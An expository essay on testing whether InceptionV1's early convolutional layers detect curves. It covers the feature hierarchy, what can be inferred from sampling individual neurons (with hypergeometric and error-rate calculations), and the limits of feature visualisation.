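# Testing claims about what convolutional network layers detect by inspecting individual neurons

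## The claim that networks build from edges to objects, and why it is tested on single neurons

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to recognise images from labelled examples. It passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which computes its output from the previous layer's output, and ends with a score for each category it has learned, such as "keyboard" or "Siberian husky". On the usual account, the early layers detect edges, the next ones detect textures and simple shapes such as curves, later layers detect parts of objects, and the last detect whole objects. This conjecture is called the feature hierarchy, where a feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to.

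The conjecture is about layers, but a layer may contain hundreds of separate detectors, called neurons, that have little in common. Researchers usually test it by subset analysis, which means finding out what some of the neurons in a layer respond to and using those findings to draw conclusions about the layer or the network. "Early convolutional layers detect curves" is a convenient claim to test this way because researchers have studied the curve-detecting neurons of one network, InceptionV1, in unusual detail.

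### What a convolutional layer computes

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A convolutional layer contains filters, which are small grids of weights learned during training. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

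A 3×3 filter for vertical edges can have 1 all the way down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. 1Cademy's *Example of Calculating Two-Dimensional Cross-Correlation for Vertical Edge Detection* applies such a filter to a patch whose left column holds 3, 1 and 2, whose middle column holds 0, 5 and 7, and whose right column holds 1, 8 and 2. The middle column drops out, which leaves

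(3 + 1 + 2) − (1 + 8 + 2) = −5.

Most convolutional networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The result is the activation at that position, which here is 0.

A patch with 9s down the left column and 0s elsewhere contains a sharp vertical edge with the bright side on the left, and it gives an activation of 27. Its mirror image gives −27, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the filter detects vertical edges only when the bright side is on the left. But a diagonal edge, with 9, 9, 0 in the top row, 9, 0, 0 in the middle row and 0s at the bottom, gives 18, and so does a fainter vertical edge with 6s down the left column. Even for a filter with only nine weights, an activation of 18 is not enough to tell which of the two was in the image. Finding out what the filter detects requires varying the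 angle and the contrast separately.

A 3×3 filter fits in 4×4 positions on a 6×6 image, so it produces a grid of 16 activations. The filter, applied at all of these positions, counts as one neuron, also called a channel or feature map. The network uses the same weights everywhere because a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear in any other, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review of deep learning for the journal *Nature*. Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position within it.

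A filter in the second layer takes as input the activations of every neuron in the first layer, rather than pixels. It has a separate grid of weights for each of those neurons, so a 3×3 filter on top of 64 neurons has 576 weights. Combining activations in this way lets second-layer neurons respond to shapes. For example, a neuron with positive weights for a vertical edge at the bottom of its patch, a slightly tilted edge in the middle and a more tilted one at the top will have a high activation where those edges join into an arc. Between some layers the network also pools, keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid and makes exact position matter less.

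Each layer can therefore draw on a larger piece of the image than a single filter covers. The receptive field of a neuron is the patch of the image that can affect its activation at one position. For a chain of layers, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width as

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

where k is the width of each layer's filter or pooling window and s is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. Two 3×3 layers with a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If the first of them has a stride of 2, the width is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

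### InceptionV1 and its first five layers

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, the network now known as InceptionV1. It has 22 layers with weights and won that year's ImageNet challenge, in which programs train on about 1.2 million photographs and sort new ones into 1,000 categories. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over many crops of each picture, and its five best guesses left out the right category for 6.67% of pictures. A single network given one crop of each picture had an error rate of 10.07% by the same measure. Work on individual neurons studies a single network of this kind, not the combination of seven.

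The first three layers are ordinary convolutions. Nine "Inception modules" follow, each of which runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step side by side and stacks the results. A 1×1 filter covers a single position, so it can only mix the activations of different neurons there. The designers used such filters mainly to reduce the number of channels before the larger filters, which need more computation. The layer conv2d1 consists of 1×1 filters, and Szegedy and colleagues list it only as a reduction step within the next convolution, so their table seems at first to have four early layers instead of five.

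| Layer | Largest filter | Neurons | Positions per neuron | Receptive field (pixels, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 5×5 | 256 | 28×28 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 | 480 | 28×28 | 91 |

The five layers have 1,056 neurons, and the outputs of the seven later modules add another 4,752. (If each position counted as a separate neuron, mixed3b alone would have 376,320.) The last column is calculated from the published filter sizes and strides. For mixed3b, including both pooling steps and using the widest branch of each module, the sum is 1 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 8 + 8 + 32 + 32 = 91. Neurons in the narrower branches draw on less of the image.

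These widths limit what the claim about curves can mean. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by six researchers at OpenAI, describes neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Across the 7 pixels available to a neuron in conv2d0, an arc of that radius departs from a straight line by about a tenth of a pixel. Across 19 pixels it departs by less than one pixel, and across 91 by about 21. For practical purposes, then, no choice of weights would let conv2d0 separate such curves from straight edges, so the claim that "early layers" detect them cannot apply to all five. The same limit does not apply to much tighter curves, since an arc of radius 5 departs from a straight line by more than a pixel even within 7 pixels. A circle of radius 60 is 120 pixels across, too wide for any neuron in mixed3b to cover, so a neuron there can respond to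 at most an arc of it.

### Where the hierarchy comes from

LeCun and colleagues give the best-known statement of the feature hierarchy. In their account, the first layer typically represents edges at particular orientations and places, and the second detects "motifs", which are particular arrangements of edges. The third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of these parts. LeCun and colleagues trace the design of these networks to the neocognitron, a similar earlier layered network, and to the study of the visual cortex, where simple cells respond to an edge at a given angle and place and complex cells tolerate small changes in its position.

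They expected this order because many natural signals are themselves hierarchies. Edges make up motifs, motifs make up parts, and parts make up objects, much as sounds make up syllables and syllables make up words. This structure in images explains why a layered solution would be available to a network, but we have to inspect the trained network to see whether training finds that solution. Szegedy and colleagues had reasoned similarly when they designed InceptionV1. They expected higher layers to capture more abstract features, spread over larger areas, and concluded that the share of larger filters should grow with depth. They also warned that the network's success did not prove the principles behind its design.

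In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and looked for the patterns that excited its neurons. They took a single strong activation, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, back to pixels. This produced a picture of the structure in the photograph that had caused the activation. For each neuron, they showed the nine strongest cases next to the patches of photograph that produced them.

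Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 responded to more class-specific features, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. As a check, they slid a grey square across three test photographs and recorded the activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5. Its activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region the visualisation had highlighted.

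This is evidence for a progression, but it doesn't fit neatly with the claim that networks build from edges to objects. LeCun and colleagues placed parts of objects in the third layer, while Zeiler and Fergus mostly saw textures there. The image patches that most strongly activated one layer 5 neuron had little visible in common, and the reverse projection suggested that the neuron was responding to the grass in the background and not to any object. More important for the present question, the founding observation of the feature hierarchy relied on pictures of a random subset of the neurons in layers 2 to 5, each shown at its nine strongest activations.

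### Why researchers turned to single neurons

It is hard to say what would refute the claim that a network "builds up from edges to objects" or "recognises shape". InceptionV1 takes an image of 224×224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and nobody can survey its behaviour over all such images. The wording is also vague enough to fit most results. A claim about one neuron is easier to test. If a neuron in mixed3b detects curves that bulge towards the upper left, a drawn curve at that angle should activate it strongly, a straight line should not, and turning the curve should lower the activation. Each of these predictions could prove false, and a researcher can check them all in an afternoon.

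*Zoom In* uses this contrast to propose an approach to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Olah and colleagues think the field resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a science without a paradigm, because its members do not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge a result. Some researchers want benchmarks that score interpretability methods, and others want studies of whether a method helps its users. Both standards measure usefulness, but a method can be useful, or at least popular, without yielding true statements about the network. Olah and colleagues suggest instead studying the network as a biologist studies an organism, by making empirical claims about it that observation could show to be false.

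For that purpose they recommend studying circuits, which are small sets of features, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weights that connect them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change, so a failed prediction shows that he did not understand it. For the smallest circuits, a claim about behaviour is a matter of mathematical reasoning, because all the weights can be read. The essay also states its own general claims boldly, while accepting that they may be wrong. Its model is Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

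Olah and colleagues concede that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about the behaviour of a whole model. They reply that, with enough effort, one could break the large statements down into small ones, so circuits might serve as a foundation for the rest. This is the weak step in the argument. They follow curves through two layers and dog heads through four, but they do not carry out the reduction for a network, and even in the curve circuit they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. The small claims can be falsified, but the large claim can be falsified only if somebody states exactly which small claims it amounts to.

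The tests mattered because researchers disagreed about whether individual neurons detect anything meaningful. According to *Zoom In*, many considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial, and standard descriptions of deep learning assumed a hierarchy of them. Many others were deeply sceptical. Some held that networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to see, some that meaningful neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones, and some that earlier researchers had misread the neurons they thought they understood. Olah and colleagues take a side in this dispute. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believe that most are understandable, although they admit that some respond to several unrelated things. They also think that part of the disagreement is about terminology, since people lack settled words for the difference between an object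 detector and a texture detector whose activation merely correlates with the object's presence.

Curves are a good test case because they fall between edges, which almost everyone accepts that networks detect, and objects such as ears, cars and faces, which many doubt that they detect. Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in mixed3b detect curves, though they allow that some rare stimulus of another kind might also activate these neurons. None of the seven applies only to curves, so someone who doubts that a neuron detects faces can ask for the same evidence.

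## What a sample of neurons can prove or refute

Even if tests have established that a neuron in mixed3b detects curves, it is unclear how well this supports the claim that "early convolutional layers detect curves", because the claim doesn't specify how many neurons must detect them. If a few are enough, finding one is enough to support it, but if the claim is about most of the neurons in a layer, one out of 480 is little evidence for it.

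### Five readings of the claim

The claim that early layers detect curves could mean at least five things. It could mean that some neurons in those layers detect curves, that most do, or that all do. It could also mean that curve detectors appear after edge detectors and before detectors of object parts, as the feature hierarchy predicts. Or it could mean that the network uses its curve detectors, so that it would classify some images differently without them.

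| Reading | One neuron that detects curves | One neuron that does not | A random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons do | Proves it | Shows almost nothing | Proves it if the sample contains a curve detector; otherwise limits how common they can be |
| Most do | Shows only that the share is above zero | Shows only that the share is below 100% | Estimates the share, and can refute the claim with few neurons |
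| All do | Leaves it open | Refutes it | Refutes it at the first failure; if every neuron passes, limits the share that could fail |
| Curves come after edges and before object parts | Places curves in one layer | Shows nothing, unless it detects an object part in a layer before any curve detector | Tests the order only if it covers several layers |
| The network uses them | Shows that the information is available to later layers | Shows nothing about the others | Estimates the typical effect of removing a neuron, but can miss a rare neuron that matters |

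A researcher who examines a hundred neurons without finding a curve detector has not refuted the "some" reading, because the next neuron might be one. Refuting it would require examining every neuron in the early layers. A single neuron that is not a curve detector would refute the "all" reading, but finding a hundred curve detectors would not prove it.

If "layers detect curves" means that all neurons in a layer detect curves, it is false for InceptionV1. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) counts nine neurons in mixed3a that distinguish colour from black and white, and one such neuron is enough to refute the claim. The claim is also false if it means most neurons, at least for mixed3b, where the paper counts 30 curve-related neurons among 480, or about 6%. The nine and the 30 leave open the claim that some neurons detect curves. That is a substantive finding, because many researchers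 doubted that such neurons exist, but it is much weaker than what a listener would probably take "layers detect curves" to mean.

The number of curve detectors depends on what qualifies as one. Olah and colleagues exclude neurons that respond to lines or sharp corners, as well as neurons that detect shapes with curved parts, such as circles, spirals or hourglasses. By this standard, mixed3b has ten main curve detectors. Voss and colleagues count 30, including neurons that detect circles, spirals and S-shapes. Neither standard is wrong, but changing the standard alone can triple the count.

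The reading about order has a strict and a loose version. The strict version is that no object-part detector appears in a layer before the first curve detectors, so finding one refutes it. The loose version is only that curve detectors are most common somewhere between the layers where edge detectors and object-part detectors are most common. A few neurons out of place don't refute this version, and testing it requires comparing the share of each kind of detector across layers. Sampling is especially risky for the strict version, because that version depends on where the first detector of each kind appears. Suppose two of the 192 neurons in conv2d2 detect some shape. A random sample of 20 would miss both about 80% of the time, and the researcher would then conclude that the shape first appears at least one layer later than it does.

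Olah and colleagues checked which neurons in later layers draw on the curve detectors. They found detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which combine the curves as one would expect. This is good evidence that later layers use curves, but it doesn't show how much the final choice of category depends on them. If switching off one curve detector changed nothing, that result would also be hard to interpret, because detectors of neighbouring orientations might have supplied nearly the same information.

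### Four claims about a single neuron

One sound case is enough to prove the "some" reading, but establishing one takes some work. A later and much longer study of the curve neurons, by members of the OpenAI group that produced *Zoom In*, separates four claims that people tend to conflate when they say a neuron detects curves: causality, generality, purity and family.

Causality is the claim that the curve itself activates the neuron, rather than something that usually accompanies curves. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 in mixed3b show clocks, so it might detect clocks. The claim about curves would be false if a clock's hands and numerals activated the neuron without the rim, while a bare arc on an empty background did not. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with an invented example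 from machine translation. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that activates for doctors also activates for men, and no sentence from those data can show which it detects. The researcher has to find or write sentences about female doctors or about men who are not doctors.

Generality is the claim that the neuron responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. A neuron that responded to dark arcs on a light background but not to light arcs on a dark one would refute it. A single missed curve is not enough to refute it, because the OpenAI group found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations, so even a genuine curve detector almost certainly misses some curves. The claim has to be about the share of curves that activate the neuron, and whoever makes it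 should state that share.

Purity is the claim that the neuron has no unrelated second function. A class of images without curves that also activates the neuron strongly would refute it. Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish because it concerns everything that is not a curve. The group treats weak responses to straight edges and angles as a natural extension of the way the neuron computes curves, not as a second function. That seems reasonable for edges, since a straight edge is the limiting case of a very wide curve. But if defenders of the claim can call any unwelcome response a by-product, no response could refute it, so they should decide beforehand how strong a response to an edge would count against it.

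The Family claim is that the curve detectors in a layer together cover all orientations. It would be false if none of them responded to some particular orientation. No single neuron can prove it, since it is a claim about the group. The main detectors in mixed3b leave two large gaps, but the researchers report that "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help to fill them. The claim is therefore more plausible if double curve detectors belong to the family, but it would be a mistake to decide whether they belong by looking at where the gaps are.

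The "some" reading needs only two of the four: causality and a fair degree of generality, since a neuron that detects clocks, or only one particular arc, is not a curve detector. It does not need purity. If every curve detector in mixed3b also responded to dog fur, some neurons would still detect curves, although curves would be harder for later layers to distinguish from fur. It does not need family either, because a layer that detected only curves bulging to the left would still detect some curves.

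### Making the prediction before looking

In each of these cases, the researcher has to decide what would count as a failure before seeing the result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes the general case for this, arguing that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and that this has sometimes led to illusory progress. Methods that highlight the "important" parts of an image, or measure the semantic properties of single neurons, give researchers an impression of what a network is doing. This can be a good starting point, but it becomes a hypothesis only when someone states which outcome would support it and which null outcome would count against it.

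A researcher might call a neuron a curve detector because he sees an arc in each of the nine images that activate it most. If he had seen wheels, he would have called it a wheel detector, and if he had seen no pattern, he might have moved on to the next neuron. Nothing he could have seen would have counted against his description, because he took it from the images. He could have used the same images to test a description he already had.

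To test whether a neuron detects curves, a researcher might predict that drawn arcs at its preferred orientation will activate it at least five times as strongly as straight lines of the same length and contrast. The null outcome is that arcs and lines activate it about equally. The factor of five is arbitrary, and a ratio of three would need some discussion, but the researcher could not present it as a success.

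Leavitt and Morcos use curve detection to illustrate a range of hypotheses from weak to strong, and they regard existence proofs as weak evidence about a network. Suppose, for example, that someone tests all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers for a preference for curves, with a test that a neuron with no such preference passes 5% of the time. About 53 neurons would pass even if none of them had the preference, so the prediction that some early neuron prefers curves to lines could hardly fail. A successful prediction that ten particular neurons that passed will pass again on new images, each at its own orientation, would be much stronger evidence, because it could easily have failed. Leavitt and Morcos's argument is a reason to register predictions in advance, as medical researchers register clinical trials, though they do not explicitly ask for this.

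Lee and colleagues took up this argument in 2026. They argue that methods that intervene on a network come closer to the standard than heatmaps and visualisations, because they more often lead to hypotheses that could be shown to be false. But many of the features these methods find still fall short. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours, or affect similar inputs differently, and several distinct features may appear to explain the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues conclude that a falsifiable claim needs a stable unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success and failure. Researchers can't guarantee a stable unit, since that depends on the network, but they can always state their criteria.

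*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated method for proposing and testing descriptions of what a neuron detects. The method clusters the 20 images that most strongly activate the neuron, then uses a model that matches images with text to propose a description of each cluster. It generates new images from each description and measures the activation rate, the share of them that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. For one neuron in ResNet-18, a more recent image classifier than InceptionV1, the method proposed "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the coats and 0.26 for the beards, and Ji and colleagues infer that the beard description may be wrong.

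This test is informative because both descriptions had seemed to fit the images, yet one of them scored only 0.26. By construction, only 1% of the original images exceed the threshold, so beards activated the neuron about 26 times as often as an ordinary image would. The score therefore supports the claim that beards tend to activate this neuron, but it counts heavily against the claim that the neuron detects beards and nothing else.

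### Ways of choosing the neurons

A well-tested neuron may still be unrepresentative of its layer. Researchers select neurons by hand, by a score, at random, or at random within each branch of a layer, or they include every neuron. The method they use affects what they can infer.

Researchers who pick neurons by hand usually pick ones they can understand. Such a sample can support a claim about some neurons in a layer, which needs only one good case, but not a claim about most of them, because it leaves out the neurons that would have lowered the share. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from InceptionV1 on how much hand-picking skews the results. Participants saw images that strongly activate a neuron and chose which of two new photographs would also activate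 it strongly. They did slightly better with neurons that earlier researchers had selected as especially interpretable than with randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment is weak evidence that hand-picking makes no difference. Only ten people took part, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The hand-picked neurons all came from the type of branch that begins with pooling, and for two layers Borowski and colleagues had to do the picking themselves. The task was also fairly easy, because one photograph produced a very high activation and the other a very low one. People could answer correctly without knowing what the neuron detects, for instance by matching two photographs of clocks.

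Choosing by score means measuring some property of every neuron, such as how much more strongly it responds to drawn arcs than to lines, and inspecting the neurons with the highest scores. This finds rare kinds of neurons far more quickly than a random search. But the highest scores are partly luck, because some neurons happen to respond well to the particular arcs used. On average, the top neurons will score lower on a second set of arcs. Choosing neurons with one set of images and testing them with another corrects for this.

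Ji and colleagues use two such filters. They first keep only neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median activation, which excludes neurons without a clear preference. After testing the proposed descriptions, they discard those with a below-average activation rate and recalculate the average from the rest. For ResNet-50, the final average is 86%, compared with 58% for the best competing method. Without this verification step it is 73%, so nearly half of the advantage comes from discarding descriptions that did badly. This makes sense if the aim is a list of reliable descriptions, but 86% is not an estimate of how well such descriptions fit a layer's neurons in general.

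In a random sample, every neuron has the same chance of selection, so the sample can support a conclusion about the whole layer, but only if the researcher reports every neuron drawn. If the researcher draws 20 neurons and replaces seven because they are baffling, the sample is no longer random.

In an ordinary layer, the first 20 neurons are as good a sample as a random 20, because training doesn't favor any particular position in the list for curve detectors. But the layers of InceptionV1 have branches from mixed3a onwards, and Voss and colleagues found that related neurons tend to collect in the same branch. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. The usual numbering lists one branch after another and puts the 5×5 branch at positions 320 to 415 (counting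 from 0), so the first 300 neurons of mixed3b include no curve detectors.

Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a separate random sample from each branch or layer. The researcher must then weight each sample's result by the size of the branch or layer it came from. Suppose he inspects 20 neurons from each of the four branches of mixed3b and finds two curve detectors, both in the 5×5 branch. That is 10% of the sample from a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, so the estimated share for the layer is 2%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 2 in 80, or 2.5%.

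A branch doesn't necessarily have the same speciality in every layer. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has no curve detectors but contains all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white. Voss and colleagues take this as a sign that filter size alone does not explain where curve detectors are found. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports specialised branches in all five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, so stratifying by branch is advisable there too.

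Inspecting every neuron removes sampling error. The OpenAI group did this for the first five layers, but it spent months on some neurons and only a few minutes on others. A complete survey therefore tends to replace sampling errors with labelling errors. It can also miss curve features that no single neuron represents, such as those reported in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024).

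### How many neurons are enough

For a random sample, one can calculate the chance of missing every curve detector. If a layer has N neurons, K of which are curve detectors, and a researcher draws n of them without replacement, that chance is

P(none) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is a case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite collection. The numerator counts the samples that contain no curve detectors, and the denominator counts all possible samples. For mixed3b, with N = 480, K = 10 and n = 20, the formula simplifies to

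(460/480) × (459/479) × … × (451/471) ≈ 0.65.

A sample of twenty neurons would miss all ten curve detectors about two-thirds of the time. The table compares it with other samples from the same layer.

| Sample from mixed3b | Chance of missing all ten curve detectors |
|---|---|
| 20 from the whole layer | 65% |
| 5 from each of the four branches | 57% |
| 20 from the 5×5 branch | 8.5% |
| 124 from the whole layer | 4.9% |
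| 24 from the 5×5 branch | 4.8% |

A researcher who samples neurons at random from the whole layer needs 124 of them, about a quarter of the layer, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one curve detector. If the researcher already knows to search the 5×5 branch, 24 are enough. Stratifying by branch without that knowledge helps only a little. A random sample of 20 neurons from the whole layer has a 65% chance of missing all ten curve detectors. Taking five from each of the four branches lowers that chance to 57%, and sampling each branch in proportion to its size, which means four from the 5×5 branch, lowers it to 64%. Knowing which branch to search helps much more, but in InceptionV1 people knew this because somebody had already looked through the layer.

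These figures also depend on the definition of a curve detector. If all 30 curve-related neurons count, a random sample of 20 misses every one of them about 27% of the time, and a sample of 45 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Testing the family claim requires all ten main detectors, to check whether they cover every orientation, and a 95% chance of drawing all ten requires a sample of 478 of the 480 neurons. A sensible researcher would instead find one curve detector and then search for its relatives by score, rather than drawing a random sample.

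A small random sample is much more informative about the claim that most neurons in a layer detect curves than about the claim that some do. If at least half the neurons detected curves, the chance of finding no curve detector among five random neurons would be at most 1 in 32, or about 3%, so five failures are enough to reject the claim at the usual 5% level. The chance of 20 failures would be below one in a million, which makes them overwhelming evidence against "most", even though they can be very weak evidence against "some".

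If every neuron in a random sample passes, the sample size sets an upper limit on the share of the layer that would plausibly fail. If that share is f, the chance that all n sampled neurons pass is about (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 20 passes and no failures, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 15% of the neurons would fail. The limit falls to 5% after 60 passes and 1% after 300. In a layer of only 480 neurons, the true limits are somewhat lower because a large sample leaves few neurons unexamined. The limit reaches zero only when the whole layer has been examined, so a smaller sample can't prove a claim about all the neurons.

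The rule applies to images as well as neurons, so it can be used to test purity. If a researcher draws 300 images at random from those that strongly activate a neuron and finds a curve in each, he can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such images lack one. With only nine random images, a second function could account for more than a quarter of the strong activations and still be missed. The nine strongest activations, which Zeiler and Fergus showed for each neuron, do not support even that weaker conclusion, because they are not a random sample. A neuron might respond to curves at its maximum activation and to something else at half that level.

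### When the labels are sometimes wrong

These calculations assume that the researcher always recognises a curve detector. Suppose instead that the researcher, or a program, correctly identifies 90% of the neurons that detect curves (the sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of those that do not (the specificity). These numbers are illustrative, but they don't seem too pessimistic for a quick inspection.

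In all of mixed3b, this labeller would flag 9 of the 10 curve detectors and an average of 23.5 (5%) of the other 470 neurons. Only about 28% of the neurons he flagged would be curve detectors, because curve detectors are so rare in the layer that a small error rate among the other neurons produces more false positives than true ones. In the 5×5 branch, where 10 of 96 neurons are curve detectors, about 68% of the neurons he flagged would be curve detectors.

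His estimate of the share would be wrong as well. He would report that nearly 7% of the layer detects curves, when the true figure is 2%. If he knows his own error rates, he can correct for this by subtracting the 5% of false alarms and dividing by the difference between 90% and 5%:

(0.0677 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.021.

That repairs the total, but it does not tell him which neurons are the real curve detectors.

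This matters even for the "some" reading. In a random sample of 20 neurons that contains no curve detectors, the labeller would flag at least one neuron 64% of the time. If he concluded from this that the layer detects curves, he would be wrong. A second test of the same accuracy would help considerably. About 87% of the neurons in mixed3b that passed both tests would be curve detectors, though he would miss roughly two of the real ones.

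The 87% figure assumes that the two tests err independently. Two people who look at the same photographs of clocks will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. A test that uses only drawn arcs, or one that examines the neuron's weights, can also be wrong, but the clocks in the photographs wouldn't be the cause.

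## Images optimised to excite a neuron, and how far they can be trusted

Feature visualisation examines a neuron without using photographs. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time until the neuron's activation stops rising. The researcher then looks at the resulting image to see what the neuron detects. Objects that happen to appear in photographs, such as clocks, can't mislead the researcher unless the program also generates them.

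The method goes back to a 2009 technical report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the Université de Montréal. As Feucht and Bau explain, Erhan looked for the image x that most activated a neuron, among all images with a fixed norm, ‖x‖ = ρ. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images for early neurons showed lines and curves in particular positions, and those for late neurons showed whole digits. These first results therefore looked like the feature hierarchy, but they are weaker evidence about photographs because digits consist of little except lines and curves.

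### From noise to an image

To improve the image, the program needs the gradient, which gives for each pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step of the procedure as

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x,

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x and η is the size of the step. Repeating the step leads to a local maximum, which is an image that no small change would improve. There may be a better image elsewhere that the program never reaches.

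The optimisation can be done by hand for the 3×3 vertical-edge filter, with its columns of 1s, 0s and −1s, because the gradient is the filter itself, whatever the patch. Suppose the starting noise is a patch with 3, 1 and 2 in the left column, 0, 5 and 7 in the middle and 1, 8 and 2 on the right, for which the filter gives −5. The program has to use this value and not the activation after the ReLU, because the ReLU's gradient is zero for negative inputs. With η = 1, the first step adds 1 to each pixel on the left and subtracts 1 from each on the right, which raises the result to 1. If pixels must stay between 0 and 9, the left column is all 9s and the right column all 0s after eight steps. The activation is then 27, the highest possible, and the middle column still contains 0, 5 and 7.

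Someone who looked at this patch might think the uneven middle column mattered to the filter, when it is only left over from the noise. To get cleaner images, researchers subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. *SALVE* (2025) uses two common penalties. One is on large pixel values, and the other is on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the example, giving the middle column a single shade lowers the total variation from 34 to 27 and leaves the activation at 27, so the best patch is now a clean edge. But the clean middle column comes from the penalty and is no more informative about the filter than the noise was. If λ is greater than 1, the best patch is a uniform grey, with no edge at all.

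Without such a constraint, the program tends to produce fine-grained patterns in real networks that activate the neuron strongly but look like static to a person. Another remedy is to shift or rotate the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined several of these techniques in *Feature Visualization* (2017), and most later work on InceptionV1 uses their version. Researchers can maximise the neuron's activation at one position or its average over all positions. The experiments with human participants described below used the average.

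A single run can also miss things. If a neuron responded equally to curves and to dog fur, the program might climb towards curves every time. The 2017 method therefore has an option to optimise several images at once and penalise them for resembling one another. The program then maximises

Σₖ [a(xₖ) − λR(xₖ)] − μ Σⱼ﹤ₖ S(xⱼ, xₖ),

where S(xⱼ, xₖ) is the similarity of two of the images and μ sets how much diversity counts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured similarity by comparing which neurons in a layer tend to be active together for each image.

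The diversity term reveals a second function only if that function is strong enough. Suppose curves give an activation of 10 and fur gives 5. Replacing an image of a curve with one of fur lowers the total activation by 5, so fur will appear only if the reduction in similarity, weighted by μ, is greater than 5. Raising μ makes this more likely, but if μ is too high the program will return images that differ from one another and barely activate the neuron.

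### Curves every time

The OpenAI group that studied the curve detectors in mixed3b got images of curves from every run, even with the diversity term. Each image shows an arc at the neuron's preferred orientation, with bright, opposite colours on its two sides and small perpendicular lines along it, which the group calls "combing". The group regards the consistency across runs as strong evidence that the neurons do not respond about equally to several unrelated things. That seems right, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing unrelated excites them half as strongly as curves do.

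The regulariser is unlikely to be the source of the curves, although a penalty on total variation favours smooth boundaries. Researchers have used the same method on all the neurons of the network, and most of the images do not show arcs. A penalty that is the same for every neuron also would not explain why each curve detector produces an arc at its own orientation.

The group also argues that these images are causal evidence. In a collection of photographs, arcs appear together with clock hands and numerals, and the researcher can only observe the combination. In feature visualisation, the program intervenes by changing the pixels to raise the activation. If a curve emerges from noise without a clock, it does so because drawing the curve raised the activation.

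This is a good argument that a curve can activate the neuron strongly. It doesn't show that only curves can, or separate the effect of the arc from those of the colours and the combing. Most importantly, it concerns only the extreme of the neuron's response. The optimised image shows what produces the highest activation the program could find, but neuron 379 is active at only about 11% of positions in ordinary images, and usually weakly. The group acknowledges that a neuron might behave quite differently at lower activations, and uses real images to find out.

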